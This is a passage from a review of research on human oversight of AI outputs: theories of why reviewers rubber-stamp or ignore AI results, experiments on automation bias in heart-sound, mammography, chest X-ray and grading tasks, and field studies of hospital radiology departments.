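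This theory would lead us to expect a department that counts signatures and never measures its catch rate. It would also explain why an organisation might prefer not to plant errors to test its reviewers, even if it could. However, Meyer and Rowan describe the staff as committed rather than fraudulent. Employees quietly sort things out among themselves so that the work runs smoothly, much as the radiologist does with her workaround for false alarms.

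The theory also implies that decoupling should be most common where outsiders find it hard to judge the product. Meyer and Rowan point out that a customer can inspect a car, but a court cannot as easily discredit a high school graduate. Review for show should therefore be more common in recruitment, where mistakes seldom come to light, than in radiology.

Activity theorists and Meyer and Rowan disagree most about what happens next. Engeström treats contradictions as the source of change, while Meyer and Rowan call a loose link between rules and work "a stable solution". If a hospital kept up a nominal review for ten years without trouble, Meyer and Rowan would have the better explanation. But Engeström allows for long periods of stagnation, so the example would count against him only if the staff felt no conflict between the two demands.

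### Discretion and blame

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky looked at the same gap from the position of staff who deal with the public. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make policy, because they have too many clients, unclear goals and considerable freedom in individual cases. They cope by rationing their time, sorting people into simple categories and putting more effort into some cases than others. Such an official may also use an algorithm's score selectively, following it for routine clients to save time and setting it aside for a client whose circumstances she knows. The hiring manager in the ICO's case study was rationing her attention like this.

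Lipsky, like activity theorists, blames caseloads, but his account leaves more room for differences between individuals. Two officials in the same office, with the same tool and quota, may have different ideas of whom they are there to help.

A reviewer who catches few errors can still be useful to others because she can take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analysed several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. The metaphor comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the legal and moral responsibility, which protects the technology. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, notes in its summary of the idea that this may happen accidentally or intentionally. The concept describes who takes the blame for a failure but doesn't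 explain why the reviewer missed the error.

Green makes a related argument about legislation in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Many policies let governments use algorithms if a person oversees the final decision. Legislators assume this protects the public, but nobody had thoroughly examined whether it does. If people can't oversee algorithms as the law intends, the requirement does harm, because it relieves governments of scrutiny and leaves the original problems in place. The argument depends on evidence that reviewers fail. If they do, training reviewers better might be the wrong response, and the public agency might have to justify using the algorithm at all.

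Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, provide recent evidence that workers can be held responsible for decisions they have little authority over. They interviewed 16 American workers for about 90 minutes each and had them demonstrate the AI systems they used. The six doctors made the final decisions and answered for them, but the five bank employees had to explain loan decisions the system had made. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one bank employee said. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical emergency or a natural disaster. The managers thought the system's decisions didn't account for these circumstances, but they had few ways to add them.

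In the third group, which included shift workers, an analyst and managers, the system's output was the default. A recruiting director could still choose differently, but once the AI had made its recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A crew member at a chain said staff followed the scheduling system for a while after someone came to check, then went back to doing what they wanted.

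Lee and colleagues call the general pattern "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers stay accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority has moved to the AI system. This is close to the last of the five predictions drawn from activity theory, although the researchers reached it without using the theory. Elish would also expect this pattern, and the recruiting director's remark fits an economic explanation equally well, since it describes another disincentive to disagree. The study also can't separate the effect of lost authority from other differences between workplaces such as banks and hospitals, because each of the three arrangements occurred in a different line of work. The researchers also didn't measure how many errors anyone caught.

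### Criticisms of activity theory

Critics of activity theory most often attack its central concept, contradiction. Warmington, in *From ‘activity’ to ‘labour’* (2008), argues that research on learning at work tends to blur two meanings of the word: a poor fit between local practices, and the antagonism built into selling one's labour. If an override form takes too long to complete, a shorter form would fix that poor fit, but the employer would still have an interest in getting more signatures out of each hour that the reviewer sells.

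A loose concept is easy to fit to events afterwards. The model has six elements, which gives six possible conflicts within elements and fifteen between pairs, not counting conflicts with neighbouring activities. An analyst who starts from a known failure will almost certainly find at least one conflict that could explain it.

Engeström and Sannino reply by looking for contradictions in how people talk. In *Discursive manifestations of contradictions in organizational change efforts*, they used particular expressions as a first clue. For example, a speaker caught in a dilemma hedges with "but", while people in a double bind ask helpless questions such as "what can we do?" They found that the underlying contradictions were best revealed by critical conflicts, in which people face contradictory motives that are personally painful, and by double binds. They also called for more conceptual rigour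 and further testing.

This gives other researchers something to check, but it will miss some of the cases that matter most for AI review. A reviewer whose checking has become automatic sees nothing wrong, so she would have no dilemma to describe. Words alone also can't show that a painful conflict has a structural cause.

The second line of criticism concerns power and money. It begins with the primary contradiction, between use value and exchange value. Warmington can see how this applies to a doctor's medicines, but finds it much less clear how it applies to "rules" or "community". He thinks the commodity that matters is labour-power, the capacity to work, which employers buy and try to use more intensively. He argues that Engeström neglects labour-power, and so offers a good way to reorganise work within the limits of capitalist efficiency but claims too much when he calls the result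 transformative.

Rocha (2020), in *Where is the primary contradiction?*, objects that goods were both useful and for sale long before capitalism, so this double nature can't be capitalism's defining conflict. He had difficulty finding the primary contradiction during fieldwork in a British public organisation, and he thinks other researchers tend to struggle too. In his view, Engeström concentrates on technical practices in particular workplaces and gives too little attention to class relations.

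Applied to AI review, the criticism is that an analyst might describe a quota of 160 cases as a mismatch between rules and instruments and recommend a faster tool without asking who profits from the quota. If the employer then raised the quota to 320, the reviewer would be under the same time pressure as before.

Engeström's defenders can answer that division of labour in his model includes power and status, and Rocha accepts that the conflict between workers and employers has a place there. *Power relations in organizational change*, by Schirmer and a co-author, has since added two forms of power to the theory. These are episodic power, which lies in particular acts, such as a manager's order not to override the AI, and systemic power, which works through routines and technology, such as software that makes approval the default. The Marxist alternative has its own weakness, because if the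 conflict over labour-power is present in every paid job, it cannot by itself explain why review works in one hospital and fails in another.

Other critics think that the triangle describes work without explaining it. Warmington quotes a warning by Roth and colleagues that such diagrams suggest each element makes sense in isolation. Langemeyer and Roth, in *Is Cultural-Historical Activity Theory Threatened to Fall Short of its Own Principles* (2006), recall that Vygotsky wanted to divide a subject into units that keep the basic properties of the whole, rather than separate elements. They argue that Engeström's version neglects parts of this way of thinking and becomes less critical of society as a result. The rule that a radiologist must justify every override shows why the connections between elements matter. The rule may make her think if she controls her own workload, but it discourages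 her from overriding if her manager has given her three minutes a case.

Filling in the six elements of Engeström's model does not by itself explain anything. Engeström could fairly reply that he developed the model to help people change their work, and that it should be judged by whether they succeed. That defence is reasonable, provided that someone compares the redesigned workplaces with others that changed without using the theory.

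### Activity theory applied to AI

Researchers have done little to test activity theory directly on the review of AI output. Allen, White and colleagues, in *Servants and masters* (2022), interviewed 11 people who bought goods and services for the energy company BP, and grouped their answers under the elements of the model. Many thought of AI as something still to come. Under "rules", most interviewees talked about who would own any intellectual property that an AI system created. One welcomed recommendations from AI but thought that making decisions on them "could be quite dangerous". The study records what buyers expected of AI before they had much AI output to review, and it shows how easily researchers can end up using the model only to sort interview answers.

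In *From Tools to Agents*, Afshari-Mofrad and Abedini (2025) interviewed practising doctors about AI in telehealth, where patients consult a doctor remotely, and sorted the tensions into three levels of contradiction. At the primary level, doctors saw AI as a way to work more efficiently but also as a distraction or a threat to their skills. The secondary level concerned the division of labour, especially who is accountable for a decision made with AI. At the tertiary level, the new systems conflicted with a tradition that puts clinical judgment at the centre of treatment. Doctors accepted AI for analysing patient histories but resisted letting it prescribe. On commercial platforms, AI could also look like a means of managerial control.

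Lee and colleagues found the same accountability problem, and the point about managerial control partly answers the complaint that activity theorists overlook power. But the first level illustrates Warmington's criticism, because a tool that saves time while eroding skill has two effects on its user, which is not a conflict between use value and exchange value. The interviews also can't show whether doctors who felt these tensions caught fewer errors.

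### How to tell the explanations apart

Several of these explanations may be true of the same workplace, and many observations fit more than one. If almost any of them is right, a lower quota should improve review, because it leaves more attention for each case, makes a check less likely to put the reviewer behind, and removes the conflict between the workload and the rule. Cases in which only one condition changes provide more useful evidence.

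| Explanation | What it predicts | What would tell it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and skill | Catch rates fall when the tool is usually right, the watch is long or other tasks compete | Reviewers with ample time and a strong personal reason to find errors still miss them after a long run of correct outputs |
| Incentives | Reviewers check more when a missed error costs them more or a check costs them less | Catch rates rise soon after errors become traceable to individuals, with the same tool, training and caseload |
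| Legitimacy | Organisations adopt review where outsiders expect it, and count signatures instead of errors caught | Managers learn that the review catches almost nothing and keep it unchanged for as long as outsiders require it |
| Front-line discretion | Officials follow the AI for some clients and ignore it for others | Officials with the same tool, rules and caseload differ consistently in whose cases they examine |
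| Blame | The reviewer answers for errors that she had no real chance to stop | After an accident, investigators fault the reviewer despite records showing that she lacked the time or authority to intervene |
| Activity theory | Failures gather where two demands of the work conflict, and survive changes of staff | With the same tool, time, pay and number of tasks, catch rates depend on whether the work is organised to find errors or to clear a queue |

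## Experiments on reviewers who are given wrong AI output

Staff in most workplaces don't know which AI outputs were wrong, but experimenters can decide that in advance. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. The paper calls all the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited the recommendations by hand so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

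Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half had to listen and answer first, and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. Psychologists call this second procedure cognitive forcing, a popular proposal for making reviewers think for themselves.

In the first block, the participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly, but they would have scored 90% by accepting every AI output. In the later blocks they did better than the failing AI, but worse than the judge-first group had done in its unaided first answers. Their accuracy had fallen to 58% by the last block, where every output was wrong, so they caught 58% of the errors and accepted 42%. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight might count as successful if the human and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they at least do no worse than the human alone.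 The results from the first block didn't meet the first criterion, and those from the other three didn't meet the second.

Judging first showed no benefit. In the last block, the judge-first group scored 52%, about chance, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The judge-first group's unaided answers had not become less accurate, but by then the AI was contradicting only correct answers, so everyone who switched to its answer went from right to wrong. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the result is too weak to show that judging first does harm. Earlier evidence was mixed. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI, while *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a trial in which it failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

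Deferring to the AI was reasonable, given what the participants had been told. Suppose that a physician is right about 80% of heart sounds on her own, that she believes the AI is right about 96%, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about roughly 22 sounds in 100, and the AI should be right in about 19 of those cases. But if the AI were always wrong, they would disagree about roughly 80 sounds in 100, and disagreement that frequent should alarm her.

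Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. The judge-first group had just recorded their own answers, so they should have had the best chance of noticing, but only eight of those 24 did, even when asked. Their confidence in their unaided answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

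Habit or overwork does not easily explain this result. Ten sounds are too few for checking to become an automatic operation in Leont'ev's sense, and participants could replay each recording as often as they liked. They deferred to the AI from early on, and a reassuring number seems to have been enough to make them do so.

### Missed cancers and false alarms

An AI system that goes from 90% right to 0% within 40 cases is an extreme test. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used the ordinary mistakes of a commercial mammography tool. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 mammograms twice, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately chose a set with many AI errors, including 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 false alarms.

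The tool left 14 cancers unmarked. The median reader detected 71% of these unaided but only 39% with AI. Eye-tracking showed that readers also paused to look about 6% less often in these cases when they had AI (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47), so less looking may be only part of the reason for the lower detection rate.

The false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these healthy women unaided and 39% with AI, even though the tool had marked something suspicious in each case. They may have taken low scores from the tool as reassurance. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a normal mammogram as suspicious when they read it alone, but only two did with AI, although the tool displayed three prompts, scored at 35, 35 and 10 out of 100.

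Both changes could also have occurred because readers became more reluctant to call women back for further tests in the second round, when all of them used the AI. Recalling fewer women would have led them to miss more cancers and correctly clear more healthy women, whatever the AI had marked. However, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that eye movements changed only where the AI was wrong, which is evidence against this explanation. The readers had little previous experience with AI, so the results may not hold for people who have learned a particular tool's weaknesses.

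The study also gives a rough estimate of how much time prompts add. Median reading time was 25 seconds when the tool marked nothing and 34 seconds when it marked four or more places. The researchers advise suppliers to reduce missed cancers without adding prompts, but lowering the alarm threshold will usually reduce misses and add prompts. Activity theory would call this conflict between supplier and radiologist a quaternary contradiction, although the experiment didn't test how a department would deal with it.

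### Who made the error, and who will see the record

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separated deference to AI from deference to any existing answer by changing only the stated source of a mark. The study showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10, and told them that the mark came from either a colleague or an algorithm. Each teacher saw either a version that deserved 8, which made the mark harsh, or one that deserved 2, which made it lenient. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting.

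When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.4 points away from the fair mark, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought an algorithm had. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, region and other characteristics. When the mark was too lenient, teachers ended up 1.9 points away if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.8 if they thought it came from an algorithm, which is not a reliable difference.

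The AI label therefore made one kind of error harder to correct, but most of the failure had nothing to do with AI. Teachers also left large errors in place when they believed a colleague had made them, even with the right answer in front of them. A hospital or school should find out how well its reviewers correct each other before it blames automation bias for everything they miss.

The reason for the difference is less certain than the difference itself. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to the teachers' beliefs about the grader's ability, and some to beliefs about its responsibility. But the teachers reported these beliefs after they had marked the work, and they rated human graders as more able than algorithms in both versions. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though Goulas and colleagues warn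 that the differences between groups are uncertain. If they are real, it could be a mistake to choose the employee most confident with technology as the reviewer.

A smaller experiment, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), varied whether radiologists were told that the AI result would be saved. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The researchers made up the AI results themselves, without using a real AI, and made 12 of them wrong by labelling four cancers "normal" and eight healthy patients "abnormal". In one session they told the radiologists that the AI result would not be saved, and in two others that it would be. In one of those two, a box also marked the suspicious area whenever the label was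 "abnormal".

| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI result was a false "normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when the AI result was a false "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Showing the radiologists a wrong AI result had by far the largest effect. Keeping that result on file made them somewhat more likely to follow it. Bernstein and colleagues suppose that agreeing looks like the safe choice when a lawyer might later find the AI's result in the file.

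The evidence for the rule's effect is thin. The researchers analysed only five radiologists, having excluded a sixth who partly guessed the study's purpose and hadn't noticed whether results would be kept or deleted. Each of the five read eight false alarms, so the difference between 80.5% and 86.0% is about two readings out of 40. That difference was statistically significant, but the corresponding one for missed cancers was not. The radiologists also knew that nobody could sue them over a research case, so the effect could be larger in clinical work. The session with the box always came last, so practice may explain some of its better results.

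If the finding holds up, it supports activity theory's first prediction, that people will use the same tool differently under different rules. An economic explanation fits equally well, because a permanent record makes disagreeing with the AI riskier. The finding also complicates the economist's remedy of making errors traceable. A file that contains the AI's result can expose a radiologist who wrongly overrode it, but gives an excuse to one who wrongly followed it. The records that regulators want as proof of genuine review could therefore discourage some of the overrides they are meant to document. The results for false alarms also differed from those in the mammography study, where readers did better with AI. Bernstein's radiologists saw a plain "abnormal", while the mammography readers saw a score, which may have made it easier to disagree.

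### Reviewers who give AI too little weight

An experiment that tests only wrong outputs can't show whether reviewers ignore correct ones. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists worked with and without a real algorithm's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Their answers were scored against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. But seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average.

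When the reviewers were shown the AI's output, the probabilities they gave moved about 18% closer to the algorithm's. But they became more accurate when the algorithm predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Giving them the clinical history, which the algorithm did not have, did reduce their average error, by 4%.

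Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes together best explained the results. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the AI's output as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray. A radiologist can make both mistakes at once. Suppose a condition has a 50% chance of being present, and a shadow on the X-ray makes it three times as likely to be present as absent. The radiologist sees the shadow and puts the probability at 75%. If the AI has reacted to the same shadow, its agreement adds no information, and she should stay at 75%. If she treated it as independent evidence and gave it full weight, she would multiply the odds to nine to one, or 90%. Even if she gave it only half weight, she would arrive at odds of about 5.2 to one, or 84%, which is still too high.

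Giving the AI too little weight on average is compatible with the deference in the other experiments, because a reviewer who rejects most of the AI's good advice can still accept some of its errors. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar mixture among people who checked whether statements were true. Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, as theories of complacency would predict, but they still gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgment.

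Radiologists also overrule AI when it is right. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI read mammograms first and a radiologist read them second. The radiologists dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. They knew the first reader was an AI in seven of these cases, and the researchers had concealed it in the other six, so knowing seems to have made little difference here.

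The same radiologists missed another 32 cancers that the first reader had missed too. These cases illustrate the main argument of *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, that a second reader adds safety only if the two don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Even an independent, fully attentive reviewer could fail this condition, because a small, faint tumour is hard for both readers to see.

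Both experiments by Agarwal and his co-authors support the unusual recommendation to divide cases between people and AI. For most X-rays, letting either the radiologist or the AI decide alone worked best. In the fact-checking study, the best arrangement was to automate the statements the AI was confident about and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's predictions for the uncertain statements added almost nothing. Dividing cases this way is a new division of labour in activity theory's terms, although the economists arrived at it by comparing error rates. It would also end human review in cases where the law may require it.

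### When errors are rare

The AI was wrong in 28 of 60 cases in the mammography experiment and in 20 of 40 in the heart-sound experiment, but a reviewer at work may wait weeks for an error that matters. Research on visual search, in which people look for a target among distractions, shows that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In one artificial baggage-screening task, cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

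Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of patients with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that an inserted case was out of place. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with the 30% that the practice as a whole had missed in routine work. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

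The usual explanation is that people shift their threshold. When almost every case is normal, they need stronger evidence before they report something, and they stop searching sooner. This is sensible in most of life and usually reduces false alarms. It differs from wandering attention, since it also occurs when people can look for as long as they like.

But the clinic differed from the laboratory in more than the number of cancers. Radiologists in the laboratory only had to find cancers, while those in the clinic also had to get through a list of mammograms. From Leont'ev's account of how checking becomes automatic, we would expect more misses in the clinic even if cancers were equally common. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher when the patients seemed real. The baggage experiment supports them, because the miss rate rose when the researchers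 lowered the prevalence without changing the workplace. Rarity alone can therefore cause misses, though we can't tell how much of the gap between 12% and 30% it accounts for.

The cancers that an AI misses are even rarer than cancer itself. Suppose that 30 women in every 10,000 screened have cancer and that the AI misses six of these cancers. A reviewer would then see an AI miss about once in 1,700 mammograms. In the study by Taib and colleagues, almost one case in four contained one. If the low-prevalence effect applies to AI errors as it does to tumours, the catch rate in routine screening may be lower than the study's 39%.

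Laboratory figures can also make AI assistance look worse than it is. If AI lowers radiologists' detection of the cancers it misses from 71% to 39% among the same 10,000 women, they miss about two more cancers. But the clinic still finds more cancers overall if AI also raises detection among the 24 cancers it flags by more than eight percentage points. Such gains are plausible. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* found that readers were more accurate overall with AI on a set of 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports a prospective study in which general radiologists using AI significantly increased their cancer detection rate. A hospital can therefore have good reason to buy a tool even though its radiologists are poor at catching the tool's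 mistakes, but it has less reason to tell patients that the radiologists will catch those mistakes.

Other differences between the laboratory and the job are harder to quantify. The physicians in the heart-sound study heard a recording but could not examine the patient, look at other test results or ask a colleague, any of which might have exposed some of the AI's errors. But they also had nobody waiting for them to finish, which may have made errors easier to catch.

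Making people slow down may not help them catch rare errors either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, increased detection, and they also produced more false alarms. Activity theory predicts roughly this pattern after a breakdown, when people become conscious of their checking again, but a temporary shift in their threshold for reporting a target would also produce it.

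The experiments provide much less evidence about the predictions that depend on how an employer organises the work. The teachers each marked one exercise, the heart-sound participants worked through 40 recordings, and Bernstein's radiologists read 90 X-rays per session, with months between sessions. None of them had a daily quota, a manager who discouraged overrides or a colleague who could show them a quicker way through the queue, so they had little reason to develop a workaround. The sessions were also too short to show how people change over years of use. In the experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, the radiologists had no explicit time limit and took just under three minutes per patient on average. The AI predictions made them about 4% slower. A radiologist with a fixed list would have to make up that time by spending less of it on other patients or on checking the AI output.

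## Field studies of hospitals

Researchers who watch people at work can see the queues, colleagues and shortcuts that the experiments left out. But they usually can't tell which AI outputs are wrong, because nobody in the hospital knows at the time. Field studies are therefore good evidence of how reviewers treat an AI system, but weak evidence of how many errors reviewers catch.

### Three departments in one hospital

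In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied a large American teaching hospital that they call Urbanside. Over ten months from January 2019, they watched 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. Many of the diagnoses didn't involve AI. *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019) covers an earlier stage of the fieldwork, when radiologists had used AI in about a third of the 500 or so diagnoses Lebovitz had observed.

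The three departments each had a different AI tool. Chest radiologists used one to look for lung cancer on CT scans, and breast radiologists used another on mammograms. Paediatric radiologists used a third to estimate a child's "bone age", the maturity of the skeleton, which helps doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. All three tools were neural networks that had done well in published tests, and none showed how it reached its results. In every department, the radiologists formed their own judgment before looking at the AI's result. The two differed in most of the cases Lebovitz and her colleagues observed.

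The chest radiologists investigated these differences. Their tool circled anything it classified as a nodule, a small lump that may be cancerous. If a radiologist hadn't noticed the spot, she zoomed in on it, scrolled back and forth through the surrounding tissue, changed the contrast and opened the patient's earlier scans. In one case the tool circled three spots that the radiologist, Dr T, had not marked. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another radiologist quickly recognised two circled areas as normal bone. Lebovitz and colleagues call this work "AI interrogation practices". The chest radiologists valued the tool. When it failed to load one afternoon, Dr V messaged and then phoned the technician, and worked on another case while she waited. She finally finished the diagnosis without it, reluctantly.

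In the breast department, each radiologist evaluated over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each on average. They glanced at the places the tool had marked and usually dismissed them. Many of the marks fell on scars, or on calcium deposits that had not changed for years. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one radiologist said. The radiologists also ignored the tool when it had marked nothing. One said she couldn't cancel a biopsy of an area she found suspicious just because the tool had not marked it.

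Ignoring the tool may sometimes have led to unnecessary tests. One radiologist called a woman back because of an area the AI hadn't marked, and a week later a colleague judged the area benign from the new images. But the researchers had no long-term health records for these patients, so they couldn't tell whether the radiologists or the tool was right more often.

The paediatric radiologists had looked forward to their tool, because comparing X-rays seemed like a job for a computer. They normally estimated a child's age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with a textbook that had one standard image for each year. The AI gave ages such as "11 years 8 months", and the radiologists couldn't see anything in the X-ray that justified such precision. Dr D put one boy between eight and nine, while the tool put him closer to ten. She compared the X-ray with the textbook again, learned nothing new, and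 kept her answer.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence available for checking | CT scan in thin slices with adjustable contrast, often earlier scans | Eight mammogram images, earlier mammograms, health records, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook |
| Main uncertainty before seeing the AI result | Whether a white spot is a nodule, and whether any nodule has been missed | Whether an abnormality is malignant | Fairly little |
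| Time | Heavy workload, no figure given | Under three minutes a patient | Seven or eight bone ages a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses |
| What the AI added | Spots that the radiologist might have overlooked | Marks, many of them on tissue that she had already judged harmless | An age more precise than the textbook allows |
| Usual response to a disagreement | Investigated it and often changed the diagnosis | Looked briefly and dismissed it | Looked again at the same images and kept the first answer |

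The paper describes the breast and bone-age departments as either ignoring AI results or accepting them with little reflection. Almost all its examples show radiologists ignoring the results, so it is better evidence of non-use than of rubber-stamping. Even the non-use might not have shown up in a log, because the radiologists displayed the AI result before dismissing it.

All three tools belong to an earlier generation of AI. The hospital bought the chest and breast tools several years before the study and had updated them since, and it introduced the bone-age tool in 2018. Newer tools may raise fewer false alarms or give more information about them. Even then, the bone-age tool could have given its users more information, because its developers' technique could produce a map of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced a result. Urbanside's version didn't include this map.

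### Does activity theory explain the difference?

Urbanside is a useful test because its three departments had so much in common. The radiologists shared a profession and an employer, and all worked under pressure to be fast. Lebovitz and colleagues found positive attitudes to new technology in every department, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. The results are therefore hard to explain by carelessness or a dislike of computers among the breast radiologists.

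In activity theory's terms, the departments differed in their instruments and in the object of their work. A chest radiologist had a CT scan that she could search in many ways, while a paediatric radiologist had a single flat image. The object of the work also affected how useful the AI result was. A chest radiologist worried mainly that she had overlooked a nodule, and a circle on the scan showed her where to look. A breast radiologist worried most about whether something she had already found was malignant, and an AI mark on the same spot, without a reason, did little to help her decide.

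The breast department also fits the idea of a secondary contradiction, a conflict between two elements of the work. The procedure gave radiologists another opinion to consider for every patient, but the workload left them no time to do so. The bone-age department is harder to classify. Its two instruments, the textbook and the AI tool, measured age in different units. That is a conflict within one element, but Engeström defines such conflicts as being between use value and exchange value, which this one doesn't involve. An analyst could instead call it a secondary contradiction between the tool and the profession's rule of reporting whole years. Critics of the theory complain about this flexibility.

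An economist could explain the same results without activity theory's concepts of object and contradiction, by asking whether a closer look was worth the time. In the lung department, a closer look could settle a disagreement, and a missed cancer would be very harmful. In the breast department, most disagreements looked like false alarms, and radiologists had almost no time to spare. For bone age, a closer look at the same X-ray was unlikely to settle anything. This reasoning correctly predicts what each department did.

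Lebovitz and colleagues didn't use activity theory either. They used sociomaterial theory, which treats people and technologies as inseparable and studies how each shapes the other in daily practice. On this view, how opaque a tool is depends on what else its users have to help them make sense of a result. The researchers suggest three factors that may explain why some professionals investigate AI results: whether the AI reduces their uncertainty, how much time they have, and how rich their other technologies are. These closely match the differences that an analysis using activity theory would identify, so the terms "object" and "instruments" mostly rename an explanation the researchers had already proposed.

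The object may still add something, because it leads to a different prediction than time pressure does. Suppose the hospital gave the breast radiologists a tool that helped them tell malignant from benign tissue, for example by showing similar past cases with their biopsy results, but still allowed only three minutes a patient. They should start using it if the main problem was the mismatch with the object, but would ignore it too if the main problem was time. The hospital could also test this by keeping the old tool and allowing six minutes a patient.

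The Urbanside study can't establish why the departments used their AI tools differently, because it covered only three departments, and they differed in evidence, uncertainty, time and the tool itself. The lung tool, for instance, may simply have been better than the others. The study supports the first of the five predictions drawn from activity theory, that people will use the same kind of tool differently where the work differs. But that prediction was the least demanding of the five, and without catch rates we can't tell whether the department that engaged most with its AI made the best diagnoses.

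The study also bears on whether reviewers should judge a case before seeing the AI's output. In the heart-sound experiment, judging first brought no measurable benefit. All the Urbanside radiologists judged first, and in two of the three departments they then made little use of the AI. Someone who has already decided may treat disagreement as the software's mistake, especially if the software gives no reasons. Judging first might therefore protect against rubber-stamping but also lead reviewers to disregard the AI.

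### Overruling an alarm and trusting silence

Anichini, Natali and Cabitza (2024), in *Invisible to Machines*, found reviewers who did both of these things with the same tool. Their fieldwork in France lasted 18 months in 2019 and 2020 and covered 17 doctors and two employees of a start-up that distributed AI tools. They spent about 20 hours watching three trainee radiologists use a new chest X-ray tool. They also interviewed five radiologists who had used a mammography tool for about a year, by video because of the pandemic. The mammography results therefore rely on the radiologists' own accounts of their work, which nobody checked by observation.

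The chest X-ray tool labelled each image normal or abnormal and named the type of abnormality. Its developers had first designed it to find tuberculosis in India. In one case it reported tuberculosis because of cavities in the lungs, which can have other causes. The trainee read in the emergency doctor's notes that the patient had been in hospital with pneumonia, and ruled tuberculosis out. In another case, the lungs looked enormous, which can be a sign of emphysema but can also mean that the patient is tall and thin. The tool had labelled the image normal, and the trainee agreed after checking the patient's age and build. An agreement rate would count the second case as acceptance of the AI output, although the trainee had based his conclusion on information the tool didn't have.

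The mammography tool gave each examination a score from 0 to 10. Women who had had breast surgery often scored 9 or 10, because the tool mistook their scars for tumours. The radiologists knew about the surgery and easily overruled the scores. Anichini and colleagues attribute the error to a narrow idea of a normal body, which leaves out bodies changed by surgery or drugs. The mistake occurs often in a cancer screening centre, where many patients have had treatment.

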